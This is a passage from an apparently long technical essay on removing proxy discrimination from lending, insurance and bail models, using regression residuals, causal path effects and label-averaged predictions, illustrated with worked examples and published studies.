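w = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.3s

Low education is 48.5 percentage points more common in group A, and A's members are 39.7 points more likely to live in the district. Education accounts for 9.7 of the 39.7 points, and the procedure removes the other 30. If living in the district adds 10 points to the predicted default rate, location contributes about 1 point to the gap in predicted rates between the groups, instead of about 4 without the procedure.

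The total gap is still 14.5 points, as it would be if the lender had never recorded location. With this procedure, adding the suspect covariate to a least-squares regression never changes the gap. It only helps to distinguish between people with the same group and education.

Johnson and colleagues also describe a supposedly equivalent shortcut, which is to regress w on the label alone and use the residual. In this example, the shortcut would remove all 39.7 points and lower the total gap to 13.6. The two methods give the same result only if the legitimate covariates explain none of the groups' difference in w.

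### The argument for treating a covariate as suspect

The argument for using residuals needs four premises:

1. The groups differ in the covariate mainly because of discrimination or other social restrictions.
2. Lenders and insurers should not make members of a group bear the effects of those restrictions.
3. The covariate has no effect of its own on the outcome and only stands in for facts that the model lacks.
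4. The group's average is a good enough measure of how far circumstances held back each member.

Whether restrictions caused the difference is a question for historians and social scientists. As evidence of restrictions in American housing, the Casualty Actuarial Society cites deeds that barred Black residents, zoning rules that required large plots, and a 2012 study in which minority home-seekers heard about fewer homes than white home-seekers did. However, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if nobody strongly prefers to live among their own group. The evidence of restrictions is strong, but it does not show how much of today's pattern they caused.

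Someone also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Johnson and colleagues leave this decision to others, and Frees and Huang consider it a choice for society, with actuaries advising on the cost. They list features that make a variable more acceptable, such as the customer's control over it and a causal link to the loss, and features that make it less acceptable, such as a history of prejudice. Location has some features of each kind. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) reaches a similar point using causal models, in which a consequence of the protected attribute is a proxy if people choose to label it as one.

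Companies that decide for themselves which variables are legitimate have an interest in calling them all legitimate. Prince and Schwarcz suggest, as one remedy, banning every variable that regulators have not approved. The Affordable Care Act takes this approach to individual health insurance, letting prices vary only with age, smoking, family coverage and geographic area. American legislators have therefore accepted location in one market, even though it is the textbook example of a suspect covariate.

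A private bank could accept that education reflects discrimination but deny that it should bear the cost, since it cannot reform the schools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a government could require the bank to lend on the terms that the suspect estimates imply and compensate it for the profit it expects to lose. This would address the bank's objection to the cost, but not the objection of a member of B who pays more for a loan.

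For location in car insurance, the weakest premise is that the covariate has no effect of its own. If heavy traffic causes crashes, two groups that live with different amounts of traffic will have different claims, and residuals would not show that difference. Supporters can argue that the cost should be shared because residents did not create the traffic, but this argument does not require location to be irrelevant to risk.

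Group averages are also a crude measure of disadvantage. Everyone in a group gets the same correction, even though some members of B grew up poor and some members of A did not. Johnson and colleagues concede that the estimates only approximate a fair correction unless the group label exactly captures the differences in opportunity. A measure of childhood circumstances might capture them better than race, if a lender could obtain one.

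Many covariates combine legitimate and suspect information. A driving record lists crashes, but it can also include a conviction for driving on a suspended licence, and some American states suspend licences for unpaid child support. Sloan and Warner (2019) warn in *The Proxy Problem* that proxies let one area of life have consequences in a seemingly unrelated one, and this is a clear example. If the insurer has the separate entries, it can treat crashes as legitimate and these convictions as suspect.

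An organization that has only a total score could subtract part of the group difference. In the loan data, subtracting half would give estimates of about 42 percent for members of A with little education and 49.5 percent for members of B, a gap of 7.3 points. However, nothing in the data shows that half is the right fraction. Johnson and colleagues list such in-between covariates as an open problem.

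### How much accuracy is lost

Treating education as suspect instead of legitimate raises the squared error in the loan data from 194.0 to about 206. Giving everyone the same estimate also produces equal averages, but with an error of 222.8. A bank that must equalize the averages would therefore prefer the residuals, which keep just over half of the full regression's improvement over a single estimate.

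When Frees and Huang used residuals on 4,624 Australian car insurance claims, with sex as the protected attribute, their model fitted about as well as one that left sex out. However, there was little proxy effect to remove, because the model without sex, which used vehicle value and the driver's age, already predicted average claims of 2,012 for men and 2,015 for women. The loss of fit is likely to be larger where a useful covariate differs sharply between groups, as education does in the loan data.

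If past outcomes are biased, predicting them less accurately may be an improvement. In the wine experiment, Johnson and colleagues inflated the ratings of white wines. Treating all the chemical measurements as suspect raised the typical error on the inflated ratings from 0.84 to 0.93, but lowered it on the original ratings from 0.95 to 0.91. The test favoured this method, because the original gap between the colours was only 0.24 points, much closer to the method's gap of zero than to the full regression's 0.94. The argument is also weaker for loans than for ratings, because a prejudiced judge can misstate the quality of a wine, while an unpaid loan costs the bank money whatever the reason for the default.

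## Direct and indirect effects as causal paths

A regression cannot show why groups differ in education or location, but an analyst can draw an assumed explanation as a causal graph. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) used these graphs to divide the effect of race or sex on a decision by the path it takes.

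### Three routes to a refusal

Their introductory graph has four nodes: race, zip code, income and a bank's decision on a loan. Arrows run from race to the other three, and from zip code and income to the decision. Race can therefore affect the decision along three paths:

- race → loan, which they call direct discrimination
- race → zip code → loan, which they call indirect discrimination because they treat zip code as a "redlining attribute", one that the bank cannot justify using
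- race → income → loan, which they call explained, because a bank can reasonably refuse someone with a low income

A redlining attribute is much the same as a suspect covariate. But the effect along its path differs from the redlined part of a regression gap, because the path through zip code exists whether or not the bank also uses race.

If every arrow stands for a linear equation, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Suppose that s is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, that income is in thousands of dollars, and that the bank grades areas from 1 (safe) to 10 (risky) and scores each application out of 100:

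income = 60 − 10s + noise

area grade = 4 + 3s + noise

score = 38 + 0.8 × income − 4 × area grade − 5s + noise

The direct effect of belonging to group A is −5 points. The effect through the neighbourhood is 3 × (−4), or −12, and the effect through income is −10 × 0.8, or −8. The three effects add up to −25, the whole difference between group A's average score of 45 and group B's 70. If the noise terms are unrelated to one another, a regression of the score on income, area grade and group recovers the coefficients, so here it divides the difference into the same direct and indirect effects as the causal paths.

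### Path effects for yes-or-no decisions

Zhang and colleagues define path effects through interventions because most loan decisions are not linear scores. An intervention, written do(s = B), sets everyone's group to B, and the change passes along the arrows of the causal graph. The total effect is the resulting change in the approval rate. For a path-specific effect, the change passes only along the chosen paths, while the other paths behave as if the group had stayed the same.

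In the four-node graph, with w for neighbourhood and x for income, the definitions become

direct effect = Σ P(yes | B, w, x) P(w | A) P(x | A) − P(yes | A)

indirect effect = Σ P(yes | A, w, x) P(w | B) P(x | A) − P(yes | A)

The sums run over every combination of neighbourhood and income. For the direct effect, members of A keep their own neighbourhoods and incomes, but the bank treats them as members of B. For the indirect effect, members of A keep their own incomes and the bank treats them as members of A, but they live where members of B live.

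An invented case without income shows the arithmetic.

| | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | Share of A living there | Share of B living there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good district | 70% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Poor district | 20% | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The bank approves 35 percent of A's applications and 76 percent of B's. If it treated A's applicants like B's applicants from the same neighborhood, it would approve 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60, or 66 percent, of A's applications, so the direct effect is 31 percentage points. If members of A instead lived where members of B live, and the bank still treated them as it does now, it would approve 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20, or 60 percent, so the indirect effect is 25 points.

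These add up to 56 points, although the gap is only 41, because the two changes largely help the same people. Someone from A in the poor district gains 40 points from being treated like B and 50 from moving, but only 60 from both. Zhang and colleagues note that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total gap, so a court that awarded damages for each separately could count some of the harm twice.

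They count an effect as discrimination when it exceeds a threshold, τ, in either direction. The threshold has to come from the law. They use 0.05, or five percentage points, which they attribute to Britain's 1975 sex discrimination legislation.

### When the data cannot give the answer

If income also affects where people live, the graph gains an arrow from income to neighbourhood. One path then runs from group through income and neighbourhood to the loan, and another from group through income directly to the loan. To isolate the paths through neighbourhood, an analyst needs two incomes for each member of group A, and no dataset contains both. The income the person would have had in group B is used to work out where they would live, and their actual income is used in the bank's decision.

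Zhang and colleagues call income a "recanting witness" in this situation. The term comes from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, who proved that such a variable makes the path effect impossible to calculate from observed data. Linear equations with the same coefficients for everyone avoid the problem, since one can still multiply the coefficients along each path, but the answer then depends on the assumption of linearity.

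If they cannot measure the indirect effect, Zhang and colleagues cut the paths instead. In this example, that means deleting the arrow from neighbourhood to loan, so the bank ignores addresses. This is safe as far as discrimination is concerned, but the bank also loses any legitimate information the addresses contained.

### Removing path effects from a dataset

When the effects are measurable, the removal algorithm changes only one part of the graph, the table giving the probability of each decision for each combination of its causes. It looks for a new table that brings the direct and indirect effects down to τ while keeping the distribution of the data as close as possible to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences. It then generates a new dataset from the altered graph. The reasoning is that a classifier trained on past decisions learns this table, so correcting the table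 should also correct the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two census datasets, with sex as the protected attribute and marital status as the redlining attribute. They reduced many of the variables to two values each and used a standard program to infer the arrows in the causal graph, specifying only which variables came earlier in life.

| | Direct effect before | Indirect effect before | Direct effect after | Indirect effect after |
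|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult data, 65,123 people, high or low income | 2.5 points | 17.5 points | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Dutch census of 2001, 60,421 people, occupation | 22.0 points | 0.1 points | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |

The algorithm stops at the threshold, so an effect of nearly five points remains in each dataset.

They then trained classifiers on altered versions of the Adult data and checked the predictions for other people. The next table gives the results for a support vector machine; the results for a decision tree were almost the same. Negative numbers mean discrimination against men.

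| Method used on the training data | Direct effect in predictions | Indirect effect in predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific removal | 2.3 points | 4.1 points | 80.5% |
| Disparate impact removal (Feldman and colleagues) | 0.5 points | 16.7 points | 81.5% |
| Local massaging (Žliobaitė and colleagues) | −12.4 points | 27.1 points | 76.8% |
| Local preferential sampling (Žliobaitė and colleagues) | −5.1 points | 19.2 points | 76.6% |

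Feldman and colleagues' method reduced the indirect effect to 5.0 points in the training data, but most of the effect returned in the predictions. This is good evidence that checking a repaired dataset is not enough. It is weaker evidence that path-specific removal is the fairest method, because the test used the same graph and definition of discrimination as the algorithm.

It is also hard to believe that sex had an effect of 17.5 points. Almost every marriage at the time joined one man and one woman, so being male could not have raised a person's chance of being married much in the population as a whole. A large difference in marriage rates between the men and women in the data probably reflects who was included. The graph has no node for how people were selected, and the method reports the result as indirect discrimination.

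### Resolving variables and proxies

Zhang and colleagues treat every path as explained except the direct arrow and paths through a redlining attribute. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two opposite starting points. From a sceptical viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute to a prediction is suspicious unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which the attribute influences in a way people accept. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. If choice of department is a resolving variable, that path is acceptable. From a benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable labelled a proxy.

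The starting point matters for paths that nobody has considered. In this table, income is the resolving variable, neighbourhood is the redlining attribute or proxy, and savings has no label.

| Path | Zhang and colleagues | Sceptical viewpoint | Benevolent viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group → loan | Discrimination | Discrimination | Accepted |
| Group → neighbourhood → loan | Discrimination | Discrimination | Discrimination |
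| Group → income → loan | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Group → savings → loan | Accepted | Discrimination | Accepted |
| Group → income → neighbourhood → loan | Discrimination | Accepted | Discrimination |

The last row reflects a disagreement over whether a lender is redlining members of A if they live in risky areas only because they earn less. Johnson and colleagues side with the sceptical viewpoint here, since their procedure for mixed covariates keeps the part of location that a legitimate covariate accounts for.

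A proxy can also influence a prediction that never uses it. Suppose each extra grade of area risk costs residents $2,000 of income, perhaps because jobs are further away. A formula that awards 0.8 points per $1,000 of income then takes 1.6 points per grade from them, even if it contains no address. Kilbertus and colleagues say that a prediction is free of proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. In their linear example, the way to achieve this is to put the proxy back with a coefficient that cancels its influence, which here gives

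prediction = constant + 0.8 × (income + 2 × area grade)

The lender has to know people's neighbourhoods in order to stop penalizing them for where they live.

The 2 in this formula must be the causal effect of neighbourhood on income. A regression of income on area grade alone would overestimate this effect, because group affects both. If the groups are equally large, with the same average incomes of $60,000 and $50,000 and a standard deviation of 1 in area grade within each group, the slope is −2.9 instead of −2. This is omitted variable bias again, and a lender who used 2.9 would overcorrect. Adding the group label to the regression recovers the 2 if nothing else affects both neighbourhood and income. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that such effects are generally hard to estimate.

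### An unmeasured common cause

The agreement between the regression split and the causal split breaks down if something outside the data affects both the neighbourhood and the decision. Suppose applicants' savings, u, help them to live in safer areas, and that loan officers ask about savings but don't record the answers. To keep the example simple, savings have an average of zero in both groups. The equations for area grade and score become

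area grade = 4 + 3s − u + noise

score = 38 + 0.8 × income − 4 × area grade − 5s + 4u + noise

If u and the noise in the area grade both have a variance of 1, a regression on the recorded variables gives

score = 46 + 0.8 × income − 6 × area grade + 1s

| Path | Causal effect | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Group → score | −5 | +1 |
| Group → neighbourhood → score | −12 | −18 |
| Group → income → score | −8 | −8 |
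| Total | −25 | −25 |

An auditor would conclude that the officers slightly favour group A, when they actually take 5 points off every application from it. Members of A need more savings to live in an equally safe area, so when the regression compares people in similar areas, those from A have 1.5 units more savings on average. The extra savings are worth 6 points, which hides the penalty. The groups' savings don't differ overall, so an auditor who checked savings by group would see nothing wrong.

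More data would not help, because if the noise terms follow normal distributions, officers who really did give group A an extra point and ignored savings could produce exactly the same records. Kilbertus and colleagues proved a related result without any hidden variable. They gave a causal reading to two graphs from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro. The graphs can generate identical data and have the same best predictor, but that predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one of them, so no test based only on the joint distribution of group, covariates, outcomes and predictions can distinguish the two cases.

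The methods above therefore depend on a correct graph. Zhang and colleagues assume they have one, and the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that both criteria from Kilbertus and colleagues also need a valid graph.

### Causal graphs in insurance

Insurers want to predict claims, so the question is usually whether a covariate causes losses or only accompanies them. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses a causal graph for insurance to define direct and indirect discrimination formally. The same three researchers give a simple graph in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (2026), where the model of car affects the cost of claims directly, while credit history is related to claims only because unobserved income affects both. They prefer the term "proxy effects" to "proxies" because a covariate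 can cause claims and still pick up some of a protected attribute's effect. In their model of prices, they assume that there are no unobserved confounders (common causes such as income in the graph).

A graph can also show when a correction has a causal meaning. *Causal Inference and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, a 2023 slide deck by Côté, Côté and Charpentier, uses invented car insurance data in which 95 percent of nurses' policies belong to women and 90 percent of mechanics' belong to men. Without sex in the model, mechanics pay $175 more than nurses. When predictions are averaged over the same mix of sexes for both jobs (the label-averaged prediction), mechanics pay about $37 more. The $37 is the effect of occupation on claims only if sex influences both occupation and claims and no other unmeasured factor does. Researchers still disagree about how much the label-averaged price needs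 a causal justification.

Hardy, Araiza Iturria and Marriott (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show how such a price can go wrong. In their example, a credit rating below 500 is a sign of recklessness in one racial group but is unrelated to risk in the other. Averaging over race then overcharges people with low ratings in the second group and undercharges those in the first. Hardy and colleagues generally prefer the averaged price when the protected attribute is a confounder or when averaging would reduce a historical disadvantage. If the attribute has no direct effect on losses, they would leave it out, because measurement errors could make the correction respond to false correlations. Araiza Iturria's thesis, *Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, also bases the choice on which covariates cause losses and on the social context.

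Hardy and colleagues also simulated car insurance in Wisconsin, where they could set the causes themselves. The simulated Black policyholders claimed slightly more often than white ones (0.200 claims a year against 0.187), but their average claim was smaller ($5,282 against $6,536). Pricing every claim at the overall average of $6,388 would therefore overcharge Black policyholders by about 21 percent, even if their number of claims were predicted correctly. Of the four models of claim size they compared, only the one that used every rating factor, including zip code, passed all their tests for discrimination. If a fair price is one that matches expected costs, deleting the path through location could have made these prices less fair.

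They nevertheless call causal graphs subjective and ask whether the judgement involved could introduce more bias. This is a reasonable worry when the company that sets the prices also draws the graph.

### Can race be a cause?

Every path effect above starts with changing a person's group, and it is unclear what that would mean. Kilbertus and colleagues describe interventions on race or gender as "notoriously difficult to conceptualize" and point out that nobody can run a randomized trial of them. They suggest intervening instead on things that signal race, such as a name, physical appearance or the language spoken at home.

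This works well for direct discrimination. Zhang and colleagues interpret the direct effect as what would happen if someone told the bank that its Black applicants were white. That would change what the bank believes, and a researcher could test the effect by sending the same application under two names.

The indirect effect is harder to interpret, because it depends on where Black applicants would live if they were white. Changing someone's race on the day of the application would not move them to another neighbourhood, while changing it at birth might also change their parents, their school and most of their life. An analyst has to choose which of these hypothetical changes to use, and cannot determine that from the data.

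Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute, so that the difference between groups equals the attribute's total effect. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) gives a counterexample in car insurance, where religion is related to accidents through a "backdoor path" and not because it causes them. Upbringing, for instance, might influence both religion and driving. A similar problem arises with race. Parents' race influences both their child's race and their own wealth, which in turn influences the child's income. Part of the income gap would then not be an effect of the child's own race, although most people who worry about inherited disadvantage would want to count it.

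Counterfactual fairness applies the same requirement to each individual. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes it as a test of whether a woman's premium would change if she were a man, and reports that insurance researchers have barely explored it. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid it because it requires a model of what would have happened to each person.

Johnson and colleagues also reject race as a causal variable, but they argue that their method does not need one. In a drug trial, researchers see how a patient does with the drug or without it, never both, and have to infer the missing outcome. A prediction formula has no missing outcomes, because anyone can change the group label, run the formula again and compare the two predictions, even if no such person exists. They draw graphs with arrows only to show which variables are independent of one another once others are known.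 In their view, causal effects are needed to judge whether the historical data were fair, but not to judge whether a model's estimates are fair.

The savings example supports this distinction. If the bank adopted the fitted formula with its +1 for group A, changing a new applicant's label to A would raise the score by exactly one point, whatever the officers had done. Because the regression omits savings, it is misleading about the officers' decisions, but it correctly describes how the formula uses the label.

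However, the argument covers only the label's direct role in a formula. Johnson and colleagues' own method also depends on why the groups' covariates differ, which is a causal question about people. An analyst can fit the regression without answering that question, but has to answer it to decide which covariates are legitimate.

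## Removing the proxy effect from predictions

After deciding which covariates are legitimate, an analyst can remove the proxy effect in two steps. The first is to fit the regression with the group label included, so that the label's coefficient picks up the difference between the groups and the other coefficients keep their within-group values. The second is to make predictions with the label's contribution set to the same value for everyone. A lender therefore needs group labels for past borrowers but not for new applicants.

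### One correction, described three times

Economists, computer scientists and actuaries have each described this remedy. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed it in 2011 for statistical profiling, such as predicting which unemployed workers will struggle to find a job. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, writes their rule as an average over everybody in the data. It combines an applicant's covariates with each person's label in turn and averages the resulting predictions:

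corrected prediction(x) = (1/N) × Σ prediction(x, sⱼ)

Žliobaitė replaces the label's term, βs, with a constant c, and suggests c = β s̄, where s̄ is the average of the label in the historical data. Lindholm and colleagues weight each group's price by the group's share of the whole portfolio:

price(x) = prediction(x, s = 1) × P(s = 1) + prediction(x, s = 0) × P(s = 0)

This label-averaged price differs from the restricted prediction only in its weights, which no longer change with the covariates.

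All three rules give the same prediction when the full regression is b₀ + b₁x + βs. The part b₀ + b₁x is identical in every prediction being averaged, so averaging only replaces βs with βs̄. In the loan data, the full regression is 10 + 30x + 10s and 55 percent of borrowers belong to group A, so each rule gives 15.5 + 30x. This matches the earlier estimates that treated education as legitimate.

Any constant c removes the proxy effect, so its value is a separate choice. In the salary example, Žliobaitė's suggestion keeps total pay unchanged, but c = 0 would be right if natives' pay is correct and immigrants are underpaid, and c = β would be right if immigrants' pay is correct and natives get an undeserved bonus. In Lindholm and colleagues' method, any fixed weights also remove the proxy effect, so an insurer could price everyone as a member of the more expensive group.

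The rules produce different predictions when the label's effect varies with the covariates. Lindholm and colleagues simulate a health insurance portfolio in which women aged 20 to 40 have birth-related claims. By their formulas, a 30-year-old non-smoker costs 0.298 units a year if female and 0.156 if male. The portfolio is 45 percent women, so averaging over the label gives both a price of 0.219, of which 0.050 is for births. Only people aged 20 to 40 pay for births under this rule, whereas an additive regression with Žliobaitė's constant would spread the cost over all ages.

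In multiplicative models, which are common in insurance, averaging the predictions for the two groups also gives different prices from putting the average group label into the formula. Suppose that membership of one group doubles expected claims and that the groups are equally large. Averaging the two predictions multiplies the lower one by 1.5, whereas using the average label, 0.5, multiplies it by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Every price is about 6 percent lower with the average label, but the ratios between customers' prices stay the same.

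### When premiums do not cover claims

As a side effect, averaging makes the predicted total too low in the small health insurance portfolio from earlier, which has 589 policies and 112 claims. The label-averaged rates are 199.8 claims per 1,000 policies for smokers and 183.8 for non-smokers. With 157 smokers' policies and 432 non-smokers' policies, these rates give a total of only 110.77 claims, so the insurer would collect about 1 percent too little.

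Averaging treats sex and smoking as unrelated, but women hold 85 percent of the smokers' policies, and smoking adds more claims among women than among men. The portfolio therefore contains more of the most expensive customers than the average allows for. With one yes-or-no covariate, the shortfall per policy is

shortfall = (effect of x in group 1 − effect of x in group 0) × Cov(x, s)

Smoking adds 26.9 claims per 1,000 among women and 7.2 among men, a difference of 19.7. Multiplying this difference by the covariance, 0.106, gives a shortfall of 2.1 claims per 1,000 policies, or 1.23 claims in total. There would be no shortfall if smoking had the same effect in both sexes. The loan and salary examples do not have this problem because the effects in them do not differ between groups.

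Lindholm and colleagues offer three corrections. The insurer can add the same amount to every premium, raise every premium by the same percentage, or change the weights until the total is right. In this portfolio, the last option means weighting women's rates by 48.3 percent instead of 44.8 percent, women's actual share.

| Claims per 1,000 policies | Smokers | Non-smokers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
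| Sex ignored | 229.3 | 175.9 | 53.4 |
| Label-averaged, uncorrected | 199.8 | 183.8 | 16.0 |
| Same amount added | 201.9 | 185.9 | 16.0 |
| Same percentage added | 202.0 | 185.8 | 16.2 |
| Weights changed | 202.4 | 185.7 | 16.7 |

The choice between them matters much less here than the decision to correct for sex at all, though it could matter more in a portfolio with a larger shortfall. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount can make some premiums negative. Changing the weights puts more of the shortfall on policies where sex makes a larger difference, in this case the smokers'. Lindholm and colleagues add that insurers often set the overall premium level separately and use the model mainly for differences between customers.

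Competition is a harder problem, because an insurer that corrects its prices voluntarily could lose money unless the law requires its competitors to do the same. Non-smokers make 175.9 claims per 1,000 policies. A rival that ignores sex can charge them for exactly that many, while the insurer that corrected its prices charges them for about 186. If the non-smokers leave, the first insurer keeps the smokers, who make 229 claims per 1,000 policies but pay for only 202.

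### Constraining the predictions instead

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) minimized squared error subject to a constraint on either the groups' average predictions or their average residuals (actual outcome minus prediction). They tested the method on crime prediction and on removing differences between batches of data.

For a formula that uses only education in the loan data, requiring equal average predictions would lower the coefficient on education from 30 to zero, because any other value produces a gap. Requiring equal average residuals would raise it to about 51, because education alone would have to reproduce the entire 24.5-point gap in defaults. That is a larger proxy effect than in the restricted regression, whose coefficient is 35. The label-averaged prediction keeps the coefficient at 30, whatever gap results.

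Calders and colleagues also wanted to keep the part of the gap that legitimate covariates justify. According to Johnson and colleagues, Calders's team estimated each case's probability of belonging to the group, sorted the cases into five bins by that probability, and equalized the groups' averages within each bin. Johnson and colleagues object that if the covariates predict the group almost perfectly, nearly everyone in a bin belongs to the same group. Equalizing within bins then changes little, and most of the gap remains.

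They tested this on their wine ratings, which suit the test because the ten chemical measurements predict a wine's colour so well. They fitted each method to the ratings they had inflated for white wines, then measured its typical error (the root mean squared error) on held-out wines against both the inflated and the original ratings. The results are averages over 20 simulations. The table also includes a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curves and interactions that a linear regression misses.

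| Method | Error, inflated ratings | Error, original ratings | White minus red, average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Chemistry legitimate | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Chemistry suspect | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Calders and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Forest corrected, chemistry legitimate | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
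| Forest corrected, chemistry suspect | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The "chemistry legitimate" row for linear regression is the label-averaged prediction. It matches the method of Calders and colleagues on the original ratings and leaves a smaller gap, 0.60 instead of 0.79. This supports the objection about bins but shows no gain in accuracy. The 0.60 is hard to reconcile with Johnson and colleagues' other figures, which imply that chemistry explains 0.38 points.

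All the gains on the original ratings are modest, partly because the corrections leave the overall level too high. The extra points raised the average rating by about half a point, and a formula that preserves the average keeps this increase. Using red wine as the standard, like c = 0 in the salary example, would have removed most of the inflation, but an analyst would have to know that the white wines' ratings were inflated.

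Johnson and colleagues correct the random forest by adding its prediction to a linear regression as another covariate, along with the label, and treating it as suspect. This removes the difference between the groups' average forest predictions. The correction requires the forest's output but not its inner workings, so an outsider could correct a company's secret model in the same way. The corrected forests outperform Calders and colleagues' method by a wide margin (0.82 and 0.81 against 0.92), but the uncorrected forest also outperforms it, so much of the advantage comes from using a forest instead of a linear model.

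### A price that is insensitive to the label

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, constrain how strongly a price responds to the protected attribute. They increase the attribute's value by a small percentage for everyone and measure how fast the premium changes. They then look for the outcome probabilities closest to the real ones under which the premium does not respond. They also keep expected claims the same for each set of permitted covariates, so that no set of customers subsidizes another.

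This last condition means that the method does not remove the proxy effect. Expected claims given only the permitted covariates are the restricted prediction, which already contains the redlining effect. If an insurer charges exactly the expected claims, the condition leaves its price unchanged. Miao and Pesenti show that in this case their problem has no solution in a simple linear model. The method is useful for premiums that include an extra charge for risk. In their examples, that charge is a fifth of the average loss in the worst 10 percent of outcomes. They leave indirect discrimination to future research.

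In a simulation of 500,000 car insurance policies with sex and marital status as protected attributes, the method reduced the total sensitivity from 3.07 to zero. When no solution exists for several attributes together, the suggested alternative is to solve for each one separately and combine the results, which left a sensitivity of 1.64 in this example.

The sensitivity also depends on how an analyst codes the label. In an additive model of expected claims, it equals β times the average label among people with the same covariates. If half of those people are women, coding the sexes as −1 and +1 gives a sensitivity of zero, while coding them as 0 and 1 does not, even though the predictions are identical. (The formula that Miao and Pesenti print for Lindholm and colleagues' price weights each group by its share among people with the same covariates. Those are the weights that Lindholm and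 colleagues set out to replace, so the comparison between the two prices is unreliable.)

### Two million mortgage applications

Tenev, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, tested the correction on 2,067,993 home loan applications from 2018. Nobody knows how much bias the real decisions contained, so Tenev added a known amount. Lenders had refused 9.5 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants. Tenev roughly doubled that rate by randomly changing some of these applicants' approvals to refusals, and left everyone else's decisions the same.

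Tenev then trained versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict the altered decisions from credit score, debts, income, property details, state and county. Each version refused about 7.2 percent of applicants, the overall rate in the altered data. One version made two predictions for each applicant, first as if the applicant were Hispanic or Latino and then as if not, and used the more favourable. Another, FairXGBoost, added a penalty during training for any association between its predictions and ethnicity.

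| Refusal rate | Hispanic or Latino | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | 3.3 points |
| Altered decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | 13.1 points |
| Ethnicity left out | 17.3% | 6.4% | 10.9 points |
| Averaged over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% | 6.8 points |
| More favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 6.9 points |
| FairXGBoost | 10.9% | 6.9% | 4.0 points |

The alteration added 9.8 points to the gap. Averaging removed 6.3 of those points, but leaving out ethnicity removed only 2.2, even though the model used ordinary lending data and no location data more precise than the county. This is strong evidence that a flexible model can reproduce a bias from standard covariates, because the bias was known and the rest of the data were real.

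FairXGBoost left the smallest gap but was worse at identifying the applicants whom lenders had refused. Given one approved and one refused applicant from the original data, it ranked the approved one higher about 70 percent of the time, compared with 78 or 79 percent for the other methods. Averaging was barely better than leaving ethnicity out by this measure (78.5 against 78.4 percent), but it produced a lower refusal rate for the affected group. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

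Averaging is unfair to a small group when a covariate is less of a warning sign for its members. Hispanic or Latino applicants made up 7.2 percent of the sample, so the averaged prediction is almost the same as the prediction for everyone else. But among applicants with debt payments above 80 percent of income, lenders refused 75 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80 percent of others. Taking the more favourable prediction deals with such cases, but it is one-sided and may approve people for loans they cannot repay.

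In a second test, Tenev changed approvals to refusals in the census tracts with the most Hispanic or Latino residents, whatever the applicant's own ethnicity. Taking the more favourable prediction now failed to remove two thirds of the added refusals of Hispanic or Latino applicants. Applicants from the same tract faced the same bias, so once a model accounts for location, ethnicity has little further effect. β is therefore near zero, and averaging over ethnicity barely changes the predictions. Tenev got much better results by averaging over county as well as ethnicity, but this also discards whatever county legitimately predicts. The remedy therefore depends on first recognizing location as a suspect covariate.

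### Bail decisions in New York

Yang and Dobbie applied two versions of the remedy to New York City's pretrial system, in which judges decide whether to release or detain defendants. The first, "colorblinding inputs", includes race when fitting the model and then gives every defendant the average value for race when predicting. The second, "minorities as whites", fits the model on white defendants only and applies it to everybody.

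Using data from the state's criminal justice and court agencies, they found that nearly all commonly used algorithms have substantial proxy effects that disadvantage Black defendants. Both remedies substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with those algorithms. They also considered excluding every input correlated with race, but rejected this as unworkable because nearly all the inputs are.

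If the covariates have the same effects in both groups, the two remedies rank defendants in the same order and differ only in the overall level of predicted risk. For example, if half of the defendants are Black and the coefficient on being Black is 30 percentage points, every predicted risk is 15 points lower under the second remedy than under the first. A court that detains a fixed number of people would detain the same ones under either remedy, but a court that detains everyone above a fixed predicted risk would detain fewer under the second.

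### Collecting the label

The most practical objection is that a company must hold information that many customers do not want to give. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge this privacy problem and point out that if the company has only some of the information, some of the proxy effect remains. An insurer that records sex but not ethnicity can average over sex, but its covariates still act as proxies for ethnicity.

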